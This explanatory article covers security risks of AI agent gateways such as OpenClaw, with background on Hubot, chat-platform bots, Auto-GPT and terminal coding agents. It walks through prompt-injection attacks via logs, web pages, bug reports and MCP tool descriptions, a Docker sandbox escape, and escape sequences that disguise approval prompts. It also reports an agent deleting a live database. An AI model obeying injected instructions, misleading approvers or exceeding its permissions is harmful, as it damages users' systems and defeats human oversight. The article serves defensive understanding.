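# Security risks when AI agents act on infrastructure through messaging and terminal interfaces

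## How a chat message becomes a command on a machine

An agent gateway is a long-running program that takes messages from chat apps and terminals, passes them to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude), and carries out the model's requests on real machines. A request may be to read a file, send a message or run a shell command, which is a text instruction to the operating system. People install gateways so they can manage a computer from a phone by writing ordinary sentences. This convenience also creates the risk, because text from a chat network can within seconds become a command that can delete files or copy secrets.

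OpenClaw, an open-source gateway that appeared in November 2025, has the largest public record of flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 advisories against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Each advisory is a published notice of a security flaw, its severity and its fix. Like OpenClaw, Nous Research's agent Hermes has a command-line front end, a gateway and a way to stop and ask a person for approval.

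### The parts

The example used throughout is invented. Dana runs a small online shop. Its website runs on a rented server called web-1, and OpenClaw runs on a second machine in her office. She is the gateway's operator, which means she has the authority to configure and control it.

OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway as a single, continuously running process that holds every connection to a messaging service. Each connected service, such as Telegram or Slack, is a channel, and a channel adapter is the code that receives messages from one channel and checks their senders. Everything else connects to the gateway over a WebSocket, a network connection that stays open so that either side can send at any time. This includes the programs Dana uses to control the gateway (a desktop app, a web page and a command-line client) and nodes, the machines on which the gateway can have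 commands run. Dana has installed the node program on web-1. By default the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, so she also had to set up a private network or an encrypted tunnel between that machine and web-1.

The language model usually runs elsewhere, on the servers of the company that sells it. It produces text, and the gateway acts on some of it. The model itself never connects to web-1.

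### From Telegram to web-1 and back

Dana opens Telegram and writes to her bot: "web-1 is out of disk space, please sort it out."

Her message goes first to Telegram's servers. The gateway's Telegram adapter requests new messages from those servers, authenticating with a bot token, a secret string that Telegram issued when Dana created the bot. Each message comes with the numeric ID of the account that sent it. The adapter relies on Telegram to attach the right ID and on nobody else having the token.

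Next the adapter compares the number with the sender allowlist, the list of accounts whose messages the agent will act on. By default, according to OpenClaw's Telegram documentation, unknown senders must go through pairing, where an operator approves them using a code that expires after an hour. Dana paired her account weeks ago, so her message passes. The check does not verify that she is still the person using the account.

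The adapter also works out a session key, the label that determines which session a message joins. A session is one continuing conversation with its stored history. For a Telegram group, the key contains the group's number, so everyone in the group shares one conversation. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that the key is "a routing selector, not an authorization token". It selects the history that the model will see and does not affect what the sender is allowed to do.

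The message then joins a queue. The gateway runs one turn at a time in each session, though separate sessions can run in parallel. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that two runs in the same conversation could conflict over its history, its logs or the input to a terminal program. Suppose Dana had written her message in a group chat, and her colleague Femi adds "clear out the uploads folder too" while the agent is working. By default the gateway "steers", which means that it passes Femi's message into the running task, and the model reads it before making its next decision. The task keeps the permissions it started with, so Femi can influence actions that run with Dana's permissions, including actions he could not have ordered himself. The maintainers acknowledge this and offer a setting that makes Femi's message wait for its own turn, which runs under his identity.

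When Dana's turn comes, the gateway assembles a prompt. A model has no access to earlier messages unless someone supplies them, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, so the gateway resends the background with each model call. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the prompt contains OpenClaw's basic instructions, the instructions for any installed skills (add-on abilities, often by third parties) and a set of context files. It also includes the conversation so far, ending with Dana's sentence. The gateway trusts a good deal of this text even though Dana did not write it. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the agent gives instructions from an installed skill the same authority as the operator's own.

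The model can answer in plain words or with a tool call, a structured request to run a command, read a file or send a message. For Dana's problem a sensible start is to find out how full the disks are, and the request would look roughly like this:

`{"tool": "exec", "command": "df -h", "host": "node", "node": "web-1"}`

The gateway checks the request against the tool's schema, which describes the fields a request must contain and their types. This check catches malformed requests but cannot catch harmful commands, since a command that erases the disks is as well formed as one that lists them.

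That judgement depends on the command policy, the rules that determine whether a command runs, is refused or waits for a person's approval. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes, from "deny" to "full". The machine that would run the command, here web-1, enforces them. For gateways and nodes, the default is "full" with no approval prompts, which OpenClaw's maintainers call a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. Dana has never changed the default, so the command runs at once.

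The command runs in a shell on web-1 with the node program's permissions. If Dana had confined the agent to a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what commands can reach, the command would have run inside a container. Suwansathit and colleagues say that a command run outside a container has full access to the machine's files and processes. The gateway waits for the node to finish and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then chooses the next step. It might look for the largest folders, find months of old web-server logs, delete them and check the disks again. The model would then have chosen all four tool calls in response to one sentence from Dana.

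Once the model answers in plain words, the gateway sends the answer to the Telegram chat that the request came from and saves the exchange in the session's history. Fixed code, not the model, picks the destination of this ordinary reply, although an agent may also have a tool for sending messages elsewhere. Dana reads that web-1 has space again, but unless she logs in and checks, she is relying on the model's account of what it did.

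### The terminal side

Terminals have two distinct roles here. A person controls the gateway through a command-line client, and the agent's commands run in a shell.

At her desk, Dana might use OpenClaw's terminal client instead of Telegram. What she types goes to the gateway, and the answer appears in her window. OpenClaw forwards answers to a chat app only if she asked for that when she started the client. Most commands that begin with a slash also go to the gateway, but OpenClaw runs a line that begins with an exclamation mark as a shell command on her laptop, after asking for her consent once per session. One window can thus act on three machines (her laptop, the gateway and, through the agent, web-1), and a careless operator can lose track of which one a command will run on.

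The terminal client does not go through Telegram's sender check. In the usual configuration, it presents the gateway with a shared token or password and a device identity, then signs a fresh challenge to prove that the identity is its own. A new device needs approval, and the gateway then issues it a token for later connections. To spare the user a step, OpenClaw can automatically approve a direct connection from the gateway's own machine, on the assumption that programs on that machine are not malicious. In their trust model, the maintainers also treat anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration files as a trusted operator.

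In the last step, the `exec` tool starts a shell on the gateway's machine, in a sandbox or on a node. Some programs work only with a keyboard and screen attached, so the tool can supply a pseudo-terminal, which imitates both in software. According to OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, the gateway kills each command after half an hour by default. Neither feature limits damage much, because a pseudo-terminal changes how a program behaves but not which files it can access, and half an hour is long enough to delete everything on a disk.

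### Who is asking, and what they may do

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. A bank clerk who checks a customer's passport has authenticated the customer, but must still find out whether that customer may withdraw money from the account.

A chat account only identifies the sender, and it does so weakly. The gateway can learn from Telegram which account sent a message, but not whether Dana or somebody with her unlocked phone typed it. Telegram also has no information about web-1 or who may delete files there, so the gateway has to supply those permissions. In OpenClaw, pairing lets an account send direct messages, while separate lists control who may use the agent in groups and who may approve commands. However, if the gateway has no owner yet, the first account an operator pairs also becomes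 the owner.

The lists mostly control who may talk to the agent. Once someone is allowed to, what they can do depends more on the agent's permissions than on their own. OpenClaw's maintainers say that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. If Dana pairs Femi so that he can ask about opening hours, and the agent can delete files on web-1, Femi can also ask it to delete them. Some tools are reserved for owners, but a shell command is powerful even without those tools.

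This is why the maintainers support only one trust boundary per gateway. A trust boundary separates two sides that do not trust each other equally, so requests that cross it must be checked. Dana and a partner she trusts with everything can be on the same side. The maintainers advise running separate gateways, preferably on separate machines, for people who might act against one another.

A gateway also has internal boundaries, notably between the model and the gateway's own settings. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an advisory in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, describes how one of these boundaries failed. Developers had hand-written a list of settings that the model must not change, but they did not extend it as fast as the software gained new settings. A misled model with access to the owner-only configuration tool could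 change the unlisted settings, including some that affected how commands run. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions beyond those a person, program or agent was given.

### Four kinds of failure

Dana's full disk is enough to show how the arrangement goes wrong.

An attacker can take over the gateway by stealing its token or by getting it to accept a hostile program as a trusted local connection. The gateway then treats the attacker as an operator, who can send commands to web-1 without messaging the bot or manipulating the model. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues sorted, 121 concerned the gateway's WebSocket connection, more than any other part of the system, and 54 of those were rated high or critical. These flaws are severe because every other component trusts the gateway.

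The gateway can also carry out a stranger's commands while its rightful operator still controls it. A stranger writes that web-1 needs a new user account, and the adapter mistakes the stranger for Dana. Another 119 advisories concerned the channel adapters. Fifteen adapters each had their own version of the sender check, and Suwansathit and colleagues found a recurring mistake: the code identified senders by details that users can change on the messaging platform. An operator can cause the same failure without any software flaw by setting the bot to accept messages from everyone. OpenClaw's maintainers say that in most failures, "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They give no count to support this, but it is consistent with a system in which anyone allowed to message the bot can do much more through it.

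Even when a request comes from an authorized sender, the agent may read text from someone else while carrying it out. While looking into the disk, the agent reads web-1's logs, which contain text supplied by visitors to the site. If a visitor has planted an instruction there to send the customer database to an outside address, the model may follow it. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction from its user. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists webpages, emails and tool output among the places where such text can hide. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful attack outside OpenClaw, by a team at IBM Research, on a proprietary assistant that read bug reports and had a terminal tool. The testers put instructions in a part of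 a report that the website displayed as blank space. A developer saw a harmless report and asked the assistant to deal with it, and the assistant read the raw text and ran the testers' commands. The assistant's builders had reasoned that a developer who assigned a report consented to whatever the agent then did, but that is hard to defend when the developer could not see the instructions the agent was reading.

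Only 11 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concern the text that the model reads. That figure is a poor guide to how often prompt injection succeeds, because the maintainers close reports of it unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or a sandbox. A sender allowlist does little to prevent prompt injection, because it controls who can set the agent to work, and Dana did that personally.

Finally, an authorised user can make a reasonable request and the agent can still take the wrong action. Dana asked for disk space, and the agent might free it by deleting the largest folder on web-1, which could hold the shop's only database backups. Her account and session are genuine, the tool call is well formed, and the default policy allows it. A stricter policy would have shown her the command first, which helps if she recognises the folder's name. Because this kind of loss doesn't require a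 software flaw, it may never lead to a security advisory.

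## 2011 to 2025: from fixed-command chat bots to language models with a terminal

People ran servers from chat rooms long before OpenClaw. In 2011 GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, released its chat bot Hubot as open source. GitHub's engineers used Hubot to deploy code (put a new version of a program into service), monitor server performance and set up new machines. *Meet Hubot* credits GitHub engineer Jesse Newland with coining the term ChatOps for this practice. *ChatOps at GitHub* (Newland, 2013) describes a growing library of commands that any employee could run from several of the company's chat rooms. Newland thought that letting everyone watch helped people know what their colleagues were working on and helped new staff pick up common practices faster.

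A message to Hubot took much the same route as Dana's message to OpenClaw, from a chat service through a bot to a server. But Hubot had no language model choosing what to run. An engineer had to write each command before anyone could use it.

### Matching a message to a command

Each Hubot command was a short script with a text pattern attached, and Hubot ran the script when a message matched the pattern. The pattern for a deployment command might be the word "deploy", the name of a branch (a separate line of work on the code), the word "to" and a destination. The pattern could restrict the branch and destination names to letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, and the script could reject any destination not on a list.

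A short message could still set off a lot of work. *Deploying branches to GitHub.com* (GitHub, 2015) describes an engineer typing one line that specified only a branch and a destination. Hubot merged the latest main code into the branch, two automated builds succeeded, and the deployment itself took 100 seconds. GitHub's staff had settled the rest of the process when they wrote the script.

If Dana had run her shop this way and told Hubot that web-1 was out of disk space, nothing would have happened, because her sentence matched no pattern. She would have needed a command for clearing old logs, and whoever wrote it would have had to decide in advance which folder it emptied. This was much less convenient than OpenClaw, but it ruled out most of the ways her request could go wrong. Hubot could not pick the backup folder by mistake. An intruder in the chat room could deploy the wrong branch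 or restart a server at a bad moment, but could not make up a command that copied the customer database. An instruction hidden in web-1's logs would have had no effect, because Hubot posted a command's output in the chat room and did not use it to decide what to run next.

That protection depended on the scripts. To avoid writing more commands, an engineer could add one that passed the rest of a message straight to a shell. Anyone able to use it could then do whatever the bot's account could do.

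### The chat room as the login

Hubot relied on the chat service to identify the sender, as OpenClaw's channel adapters do. An optional add-on, hubot-auth, let an administrator assign chat users roles such as "deployer", but whoever wrote a command had to include the role check in its script. Without that check, membership of the chat room was the only authentication and authorisation, so anyone who could reach the bot could run the command.

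At GitHub, Hubot refused deployment requests typed in the wrong room, although staff could override this in a rare emergency. GitHub's stated reason was to keep deployments visible to the rest of the team, rather than to control who could deploy. The rule still had some security value, since someone using a stolen account would have had to deploy in front of the account owner's colleagues.

The deployment records also relied on the chat service. *Chatops*, part of the documentation for a Hubot deployment add-on, shows that each deployment included the chat user's name and the room. The add-on's package page, *hubot-deploy*, lists a companion script that matches a person's chat username to their GitHub username where the two differ. The resulting history of who deployed what is useful only if the right person was using the chat account.

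The number of people who could run commands also grew. Atlassian, which made the chat service HipChat, said it was an advantage that non-technical staff could now run reports and scripts themselves. At companies that worked this way, server security came to depend partly on the chat login.

### Third-party bots in Slack, Teams and Discord

GitHub's engineers controlled both Hubot and its commands. Slack and Microsoft Teams also let people install apps that outside developers write and run on their own servers, where neither the customer nor the chat platform can inspect the code. In *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) therefore tested these apps from the outside. They set up private workspaces with only themselves as members, built hostile apps, installed them alongside real ones, and worked through the ways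 an app can interact with users and other apps.

Both platforms check an app's permissions at two levels. When someone installs the app, it asks for broad permissions, such as reading messages in private channels. When the app then tries to read a particular channel, the platform may check whether anyone has invited it there. Chen and colleagues found that the second check was often missing. An app with permission to post as a user could post anywhere that user could, including in messages to another app's bot. The bot would then carry out the command as if the user had typed it.

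In their tests, the hostile app got other apps to send emails, run a user's automated workflows and merge code into a repository. The code-merging app, made for the hosting service Bitbucket, asked for confirmation first, but it accepted the answer as an ordinary chat message, so the hostile app could send that too.

The team then estimated how common the conditions for such attacks were, using 2,460 apps from Slack's directory and 1,304 from the Teams directory:

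| Platform | Finding | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Ask for enough permission to give orders to other apps | 563 (23%) |
| Slack | Might act on such orders | 1,493 (61%) |
| Teams | Accept typed commands, so might act on such orders | 427 (33%) |

Chen and colleagues call the 61% a worst-case estimate. It includes every Slack app that receives workspace events, even those that ignore messages sent on a user's behalf or never do anything sensitive in response. The Teams figure may also overstate the risk, because an app can accept typed commands without being able to do much harm.

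Slack apps could also take over each other's commands. If two apps registered the same slash command (a word typed after a slash to call an app), Slack ran the most recently installed app. An app could also rename its commands after installation without notifying anyone. The team's imitation of the `/zoom` command started video calls under the attacker's account. Of the Slack apps, 1,266 had permission to register slash commands, and 270 already shared a command name with another app. These workspaces still had a list of fixed commands, as Hubot did, but no single person controlled the list.

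Slack and Microsoft confirmed the attacks but did not class them as vulnerabilities. They regarded a workspace as a trusted environment, assumed that an attacker would first have to deceive someone, and expected administrators to manage which apps people installed. But both platforms let any user install any app by default, which is hard to reconcile with that last expectation. In *Hazard Integrated*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied third-party apps in 12 team chat systems and found privilege escalation, deception and leaks of private information. After discussing the results with the vendors, they concluded that some of the vendors' security assumptions contradicted each other.

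Chen and colleagues proposed that platforms tell an app whether a person or another app took an action. They also suggested asking for confirmation through a button, which apps on these platforms cannot press. Either measure would have helped with the Bitbucket case, but the team called asking for confirmation every time one app interacts with another "user-hostile".

Discord, a chat service popular with gaming and hobby communities, left more of the permission checks to developers. Edu, Mulligan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security and Privacy Risks of Chatbots in Messaging Services*, collected 20,915 bots from the leading directory of Discord bots. Of the 15,525 bots for which they could read valid permission requests, 55% asked for the administrator permission, which includes all the others. Discord limits what the bot itself can do, but the bot's developer has to check whether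 the person giving an order is allowed to give it. If the developer forgets, an ordinary member can get an administrator bot to do things the member could not do directly. Femi is in a similar position when he asks Dana's agent to delete files.

To see how often developers wrote this check, the team searched the public code of 925 JavaScript bots and 718 Python bots for four code fragments that test a user's permissions or roles. They found at least one in 73% of the JavaScript bots and under 3% of the Python bots. The Python result is doubtful because all four fragments appear to follow the JavaScript library's naming, and a search for them would probably miss `has_permissions`, a check in the usual Python library. The JavaScript result is more believable, and it still leaves 250 bots in which the search found no check. Finding a fragment in a bot's code also doesn't show that it protects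 every command that needs it.

Edu and colleagues also added 500 bots to private test communities and posted documents and links there that would alert the team when opened. One bot's account opened a document and a link, although its advertised functions didn't require it to. A message then appeared under the bot's name that clearly came from a person. The team attributed this to the developer logging in as the bot to look around. One case among 500 bots isn't enough to establish how common this is, and the bot served only a few communities. But it does show that people who invite a bot into a chat room may also be letting in whoever holds its credentials.

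### Auto-GPT and commands that nobody wrote in advance

Auto-GPT, an open-source program that became popular in 2023, let a language model choose which commands to run. The user typed a goal, such as building a small website. The model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, replied with its reasoning and the next command. Auto-GPT ran the command, added the output to the conversation and called the model again.

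Auto-GPT 0.4.2 came with 20 commands switched on, including ones to search the web, read a page and write a file. Unlike Hubot's fixed commands, some of these ran Python programs that the model had written, so a person no longer had to think of each action in advance. Auto-GPT also fed the output of every command back to the model, so a web page opened for information could affect what the program did next.

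Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes an attack that used both of these features. The security firm's researchers set up a website with hidden instructions and gave Auto-GPT a harmless task, such as summarising the page. The model followed the hidden instructions and tried to run the researchers' program on the user's machine. Plain orders worked better than orders with an invented reason.

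Auto-GPT mostly gave the model a summary of each page instead of the page itself, which made it hard to get the program through unchanged. After about a day of adjustments, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers had tuned a single text against Auto-GPT, so that rate is weak evidence of how often prompt injection works in general. GPT-4 sometimes rewrote a line that used a function well known to be unsafe, but it did not object to another line with the same effect. The researchers concluded that it had learned to avoid the function without understanding the danger.

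Auto-GPT had three defences after that point, and Positive Security found problems with all of them.

By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command, so the attack could not run unless the user said yes. However, a user could approve the next several commands with one answer, and a "continuous mode" removed the question. Auto-GPT also showed the user a plan that the model did not always follow, so someone who approved three commands based on a three-step plan might be approving actions that were not in it.

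Auto-GPT users who enabled shell commands could list which ones to allow or forbid. The researchers found this list easy to bypass, because a single line of shell text can contain several commands and Auto-GPT could approve the line after checking only the first. They saw no easy fix that would keep the shell's full capabilities, and advised users not to rely on the list to stop an attacker. OpenClaw's developers ran into related problems with command policies in 2026.

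The last defence was the sandbox, here a Docker container. If users built the container from the project's own folder, programs inside it could change the file that set how Docker started it. *CVE-2023-37273*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attributes this to missing write protection. A hostile program could use the flaw to gain access to the whole machine the next time the user started Auto-GPT. A separate flaw affected people who ran Auto-GPT outside Docker, where model-written programs still ran in a container. A command introduced in version 0.4.1 let a hostile program overwrite parts of Auto-GPT itself, which would then run without a sandbox. Both flaws arose because a program inside the sandbox could change files that the user would later run outside it.

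The researchers first reported their findings on 14 June 2023, and version 0.4.3 fixed both sandbox flaws two weeks later, but prompt injection remained possible. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, had proposed separating the model that reads untrusted text from the model that can act. Positive Security pointed out that Auto-GPT could not adopt this, because its central idea was to let the output of one command influence the choice of the next.

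### Terminal escape sequences

Auto-GPT's approval step had another weakness, which came from the terminal. A terminal receives both text to display and instructions for the terminal itself in a single stream of characters. The instructions are called escape sequences, and most begin with an invisible "escape" character, followed by a short code that changes the text colour, moves the cursor, clears the screen or creates a clickable link. Programs use them for ordinary things such as progress bars and red error messages.

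A terminal processes escape sequences the same way regardless of who wrote them. If a visitor to the shop gets escape sequences into one of web-1's log entries and Dana prints the log in a terminal, they may hide part of the log or cover a real line with a false one. *Terminal Emulator Security* (2026) notes that people often use terminals to view records of attempted attacks, which contain some of the most hostile text a terminal will display. Its author tested the versions of the terminal programs Kitty and Konsole in the current Debian release of Linux, and both passed. But those tests look for flaws in the terminal, and even a terminal without flaws will change colours and move the cursor when a sequence instructs it to.

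A program can make the sequences harmless before it prints the text, but developers have not always agreed that this is their job. In 2021, Eviatar Gerzi found that kubectl, a widely used tool for managing servers, did not do this, according to an account of terminal flaws published by G-Research. The account's author reported the same omission in Microsoft's network tool nslookup, but Microsoft did not consider it a vulnerability.

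The consequences are more serious with an agent, because a person may be deciding whether to approve a command based on what appears on the screen. The model and the shell process the underlying characters, which can differ from what the screen shows.

Auto-GPT used colours to distinguish its system messages, some of which helped the user decide what to approve, from the model's text. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-37275*, a hostile website could get the model to repeat encoded escape sequences, which Auto-GPT then decoded and printed. An attacker could in theory have faked a system message telling the user to approve the next few commands. Positive Security tried more elaborate attacks but only managed to turn some of the text green. Version 0.4.3 fixed this flaw too.

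Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, a security blog post from December 2024, made the danger look more practical. It built on Leon Derczynski's discovery that many language models can produce the escape character directly. The post's author wrote a small program that sent a file or web page to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the reply in a terminal. When the page contained hidden instructions, the reply changed the colours, moved the cursor and cleared the screen. The post also reports that models can read escape sequences, which makes it easier to get them to repeat one. It recommends printing control characters in a visible, harmless form by default and making any other behaviour optional.

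In *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent for the terminal. The tests used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI programs to outside tools. Claude Code did not filter escape sequences in the tools' descriptions or output, so a hostile tool could return text that the model could read but the user could not see on the screen. In one test, the hidden text led the model to recommend downloading software from an address that the testers had chosen.

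Trail of Bits recommended replacing every escape character with a visible placeholder before printing a tool's output. This simple step stops most of these tricks, but some terminals also accept control characters that work without the escape character, and a plain backspace can hide a few letters.

OpenClaw repeated the mistake in 2026. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) records that a tool's title could carry escape sequences into OpenClaw's command-line approval prompts and permission logs. An untrusted tool could therefore change how the prompt looked to the person approving it. The maintainers fixed this by cleaning tool titles where they enter the program and removing a wider range of sequences. The advisory rates the flaw as moderate, which seems fair, since someone still had to be misled into approving something. Approval screens can also mislead people without any control characters.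 GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw showed a shortened version of a very long command and then ran the full command.

### Coding agents and the permission prompt

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a coding agent that runs in a terminal: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A programmer describes a change, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs shell commands to test the result. This loop is much like Auto-GPT's, but the models are far more capable. The agent can potentially do anything that the programmer's account can do on the machine.

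The makers relied heavily on permission prompts, which require the user's approval before the agent takes an action that might do harm. This makes sense because the user knows things about the project that a fixed rule can't account for. Deleting a folder, for example, may be routine in one project and disastrous in another. A prompt also gives the user a chance to catch the model's mistakes as well as attacks.

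Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains how an attacker can influence a command before the user is asked to approve it. When an AI program connects to an MCP server, the program gives the model a description of each tool the server offers, which the model reads even if nobody uses the tools. In the firm's tests, one description included an instruction to put another command in front of every shell command. The added command would have let any account on the machine read and change the user's files. The models followed the instruction, including the one in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app.

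In this case, a permission prompt would have shown the extra command, and a user who read the whole line and understood it could have refused. But a programmer may answer dozens of these prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and the harmful addition comes before a command the user was expecting. Trail of Bits called it a "faulty assumption" that people provide a reliable layer of defence, and pointed out that three popular coding tools, Cursor, Cline and Windsurf, let users turn off command approval.

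Users understandably turn off approval prompts because an agent that stops for every command needs constant attention, and much of its appeal is that it can work alone. But with the prompts off, nobody looks at a command before it runs, whether it comes from an attacker's instruction or the model's own error. Errors can do serious damage even without an attacker. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database.

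A permission prompt also works best when the user is at the keyboard. A programmer using Claude Code can read a file before answering. Dana, writing to her agent from a phone, sees only what fits in a chat message, and a task that needs her approval stops until she checks Telegram. OpenClaw avoids this delay by not requiring her approval by default.

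## November 2025 to January 2026: OpenClaw connects messaging apps to a shell

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a small tool for sending and receiving WhatsApp messages from a command line. Its author, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, first called it Warelay. Willison (2026) traced its later names through the project's change history, where the descriptions also changed as the software did more. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents". Steinberger added Telegram to the description on 8 December, and from 19 December he called the project a "Personal AI Assistant".

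The name Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, followed in early January. Anthropic objected on trademark grounds, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw three days later. Security reports from that winter use all three names for the same program.

The software became popular in the same week. *Agents Unleashed* mentions a late-January post on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, and says that Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, Steinberger claimed 2 million visitors in a single week and more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars, according to Neurohive. A star is closer to a bookmark than to an installation, but the number of running gateways also grew. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild*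 that the number it could see rose from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in under a week. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation, as Willison noted.

### Who may message the agent

Most of OpenClaw's present access rules were in place before the rush. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a document from 13 January, sets out the same four policies for direct messages that OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* set out in September:

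| Policy | What happens when an unknown account sends a direct message |
|---|---|
| `pairing` (the default) | The bot replies with a code and ignores the message until the operator approves the sender |
| `allowlist` | The bot ignores the message and sends no code |
| `open` | The agent acts on the message, provided the operator has also put `*`, meaning everyone, on the sender allowlist |
| `disabled` | The bot ignores it, as it ignores all direct messages |

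Suppose Femi writes to Dana's bot before she has approved him. The bot sends him a short code, which he passes to Dana. She enters it in OpenClaw's command-line client, and OpenClaw adds his account to a file of allowed senders. The code expires after an hour, the bot won't send him another while his request is open, and each channel holds at most three waiting requests. These limits stop strangers from flooding the operator with requests.

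Pairing is reliable only if Dana gets the code from the person requesting access. If Femi reads it to her across the office, she knows whose account she is approving, but if she approves whatever request is waiting, she may let in a stranger. The code expires after an hour, but the approval is saved in a file on the gateway's machine and does not expire with it.

OpenClaw's *Security* notes that a few workspace chat services trust everyone in the workspace by default instead of requiring pairing, so anyone who can add a member to the workspace can also give that person access to the agent.

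In group chats, OpenClaw first checks whether it accepts messages from the group and the sender. If the operator requires a mention, it then checks whether the message mentions the bot. Replying to one of the bot's messages counts as a mention, but does not exempt the sender from the first check. The mention rule keeps the agent from answering every message in a busy chat, but it offers little protection against a hostile member, who can also mention the bot.

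The maintainers have relaxed their advice on groups. In January they described an open group policy, which lets any member give the agent tasks, as a last resort. By September they described it as normal for a private room of family, friends or colleagues whom the operator trusts. That is reasonable as long as the membership stays the same, but each time the group gains a member, someone has to remember that the new member can also use the agent.

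These checks determine who can start the agent but do not cover everything it reads. By default, if Dana replies to a stranger's message in a group, the quoted text reaches the model along with her own. An operator can filter out such text with a separate setting.

### The gateway's address and login

Chat rules don't apply to programs that connect directly to the gateway, such as the control page Dana opens in a browser. Two other settings, the gateway's listening address and its login requirement, protect that route.

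In an ordinary installation, the gateway listens on the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach, at port 18789 (a numbered entrance for network connections). An operator can instead have it listen on all of the machine's network addresses, or only on a private network. In container images, which package the program with everything it needs to run, the gateway listens more widely by default, and OpenClaw's maintainers tell operators to combine that with a login.

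The login was weaker at first. In mid-January the gateway checked a token or password only if the operator had set one. The setup program generated a token, but if the operator installed the gateway without running setup, any program on the same machine could connect and change the settings. In the first version called OpenClaw, Steinberger removed the option to run without a login. Cruz found in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that the gateway still set no minimum password strength and accepted "a" as a password. By May, a gateway with no valid login configured refused all connections. Researchers also found flaws in the login itself that no password could fix.

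### Session keys and shared direct messages

Once a message passes the sender check, the gateway gives it a session key. OpenClaw's *Session Management* (2026) lists the formats, and two of them matter most for direct messages. If Femi's Telegram account had the number 2002, his messages to an agent called "main" would get one of these keys:

- `agent:main:main`, if all direct messages share a session
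- `agent:main:telegram:dm:2002`, if each sender on each channel has a separate session

The first key contains nothing about Femi, so Dana's messages get the same key. The gateway adds both people's messages to one history and sends that history to the model when either of them writes. The second key contains Femi's channel and account number, so the gateway keeps a separate history for him. Group chats have their own keys under either arrangement.

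Sharing one conversation across apps and devices is useful to someone who works alone. Dana can start a job from Telegram on her phone and continue it from WhatsApp or her desk without explaining it again.

The `session.dmScope` setting chooses between the two. A developer added it on 16 January 2026, shortly before the software became popular, with the shared session as the default. That default has not changed, but in May the setup program chose separate sessions for anyone who had not picked a value. By September it had stopped doing so, and OpenClaw's *Session management* also gives the shared session as the default. The setup program keeps any existing value, so two operators running the same version can have different settings depending on when they installed OpenClaw. One kind of Slack conversation gets its own session under either setting.

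OpenClaw's security audit command recommends separate sessions when it detects direct messages from several people. An operator who never runs the audit can easily miss that these people share a session, because the agent works normally and each person sees only their own chat.

### Two colleagues, one agent

Dana and Femi both send direct messages to the bot on Telegram. On Monday Dana gives the agent the password to the shop's database so it can tidy up old orders. She also asks for help with a letter to her accountant about selling the shop, which she hasn't mentioned to Femi. On Tuesday Femi asks the agent what he should work on this week.

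In a shared session, the prompt for Femi's question also includes Monday's conversation. Telegram doesn't show Femi any of Dana's messages, but the model might reveal the sale by suggesting that he get the accounts ready for it. This can happen without Femi doing anything wrong. If he asked for the database password, only the model's judgement would keep it from him. OpenClaw's documentation warns about this case, using an example in which Bob can see Alice's private messages.

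Femi can affect Dana's work too. On Tuesday he tells the agent that nobody needs the uploads folder any more. On Wednesday Dana asks it to free some disk space, and the history sent to the model includes Femi's remark. The model may rely on it and delete the folder during Dana's task. If Femi writes while that task is running, his message can become part of it, as it would in a group chat. By default, pairing also lets him use slash commands such as `/new`, which starts a fresh conversation for both of them, and `/stop`, which halts the current task even if it is Dana's.

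With separate sessions, the agent receives Femi's Tuesday question without Monday's history, and Dana's Wednesday request without Femi's remark. Femi's `/new` and `/stop` affect only his own conversation. Separating the sessions probably prevents the accidental leak and removes the easiest way to influence Dana's tasks.

A separate session changes what the model has read when Femi makes a request, but the agent still has the same tools, so he can deliberately get at most of the same things. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway, so Femi can ask it to find the password in Dana's conversation. The agent also keeps notes in memory files shared across sessions, so if it writes down a false statement from Femi, that statement could affect Dana's tasks. Femi can also ask the agent to delete the uploads folder.

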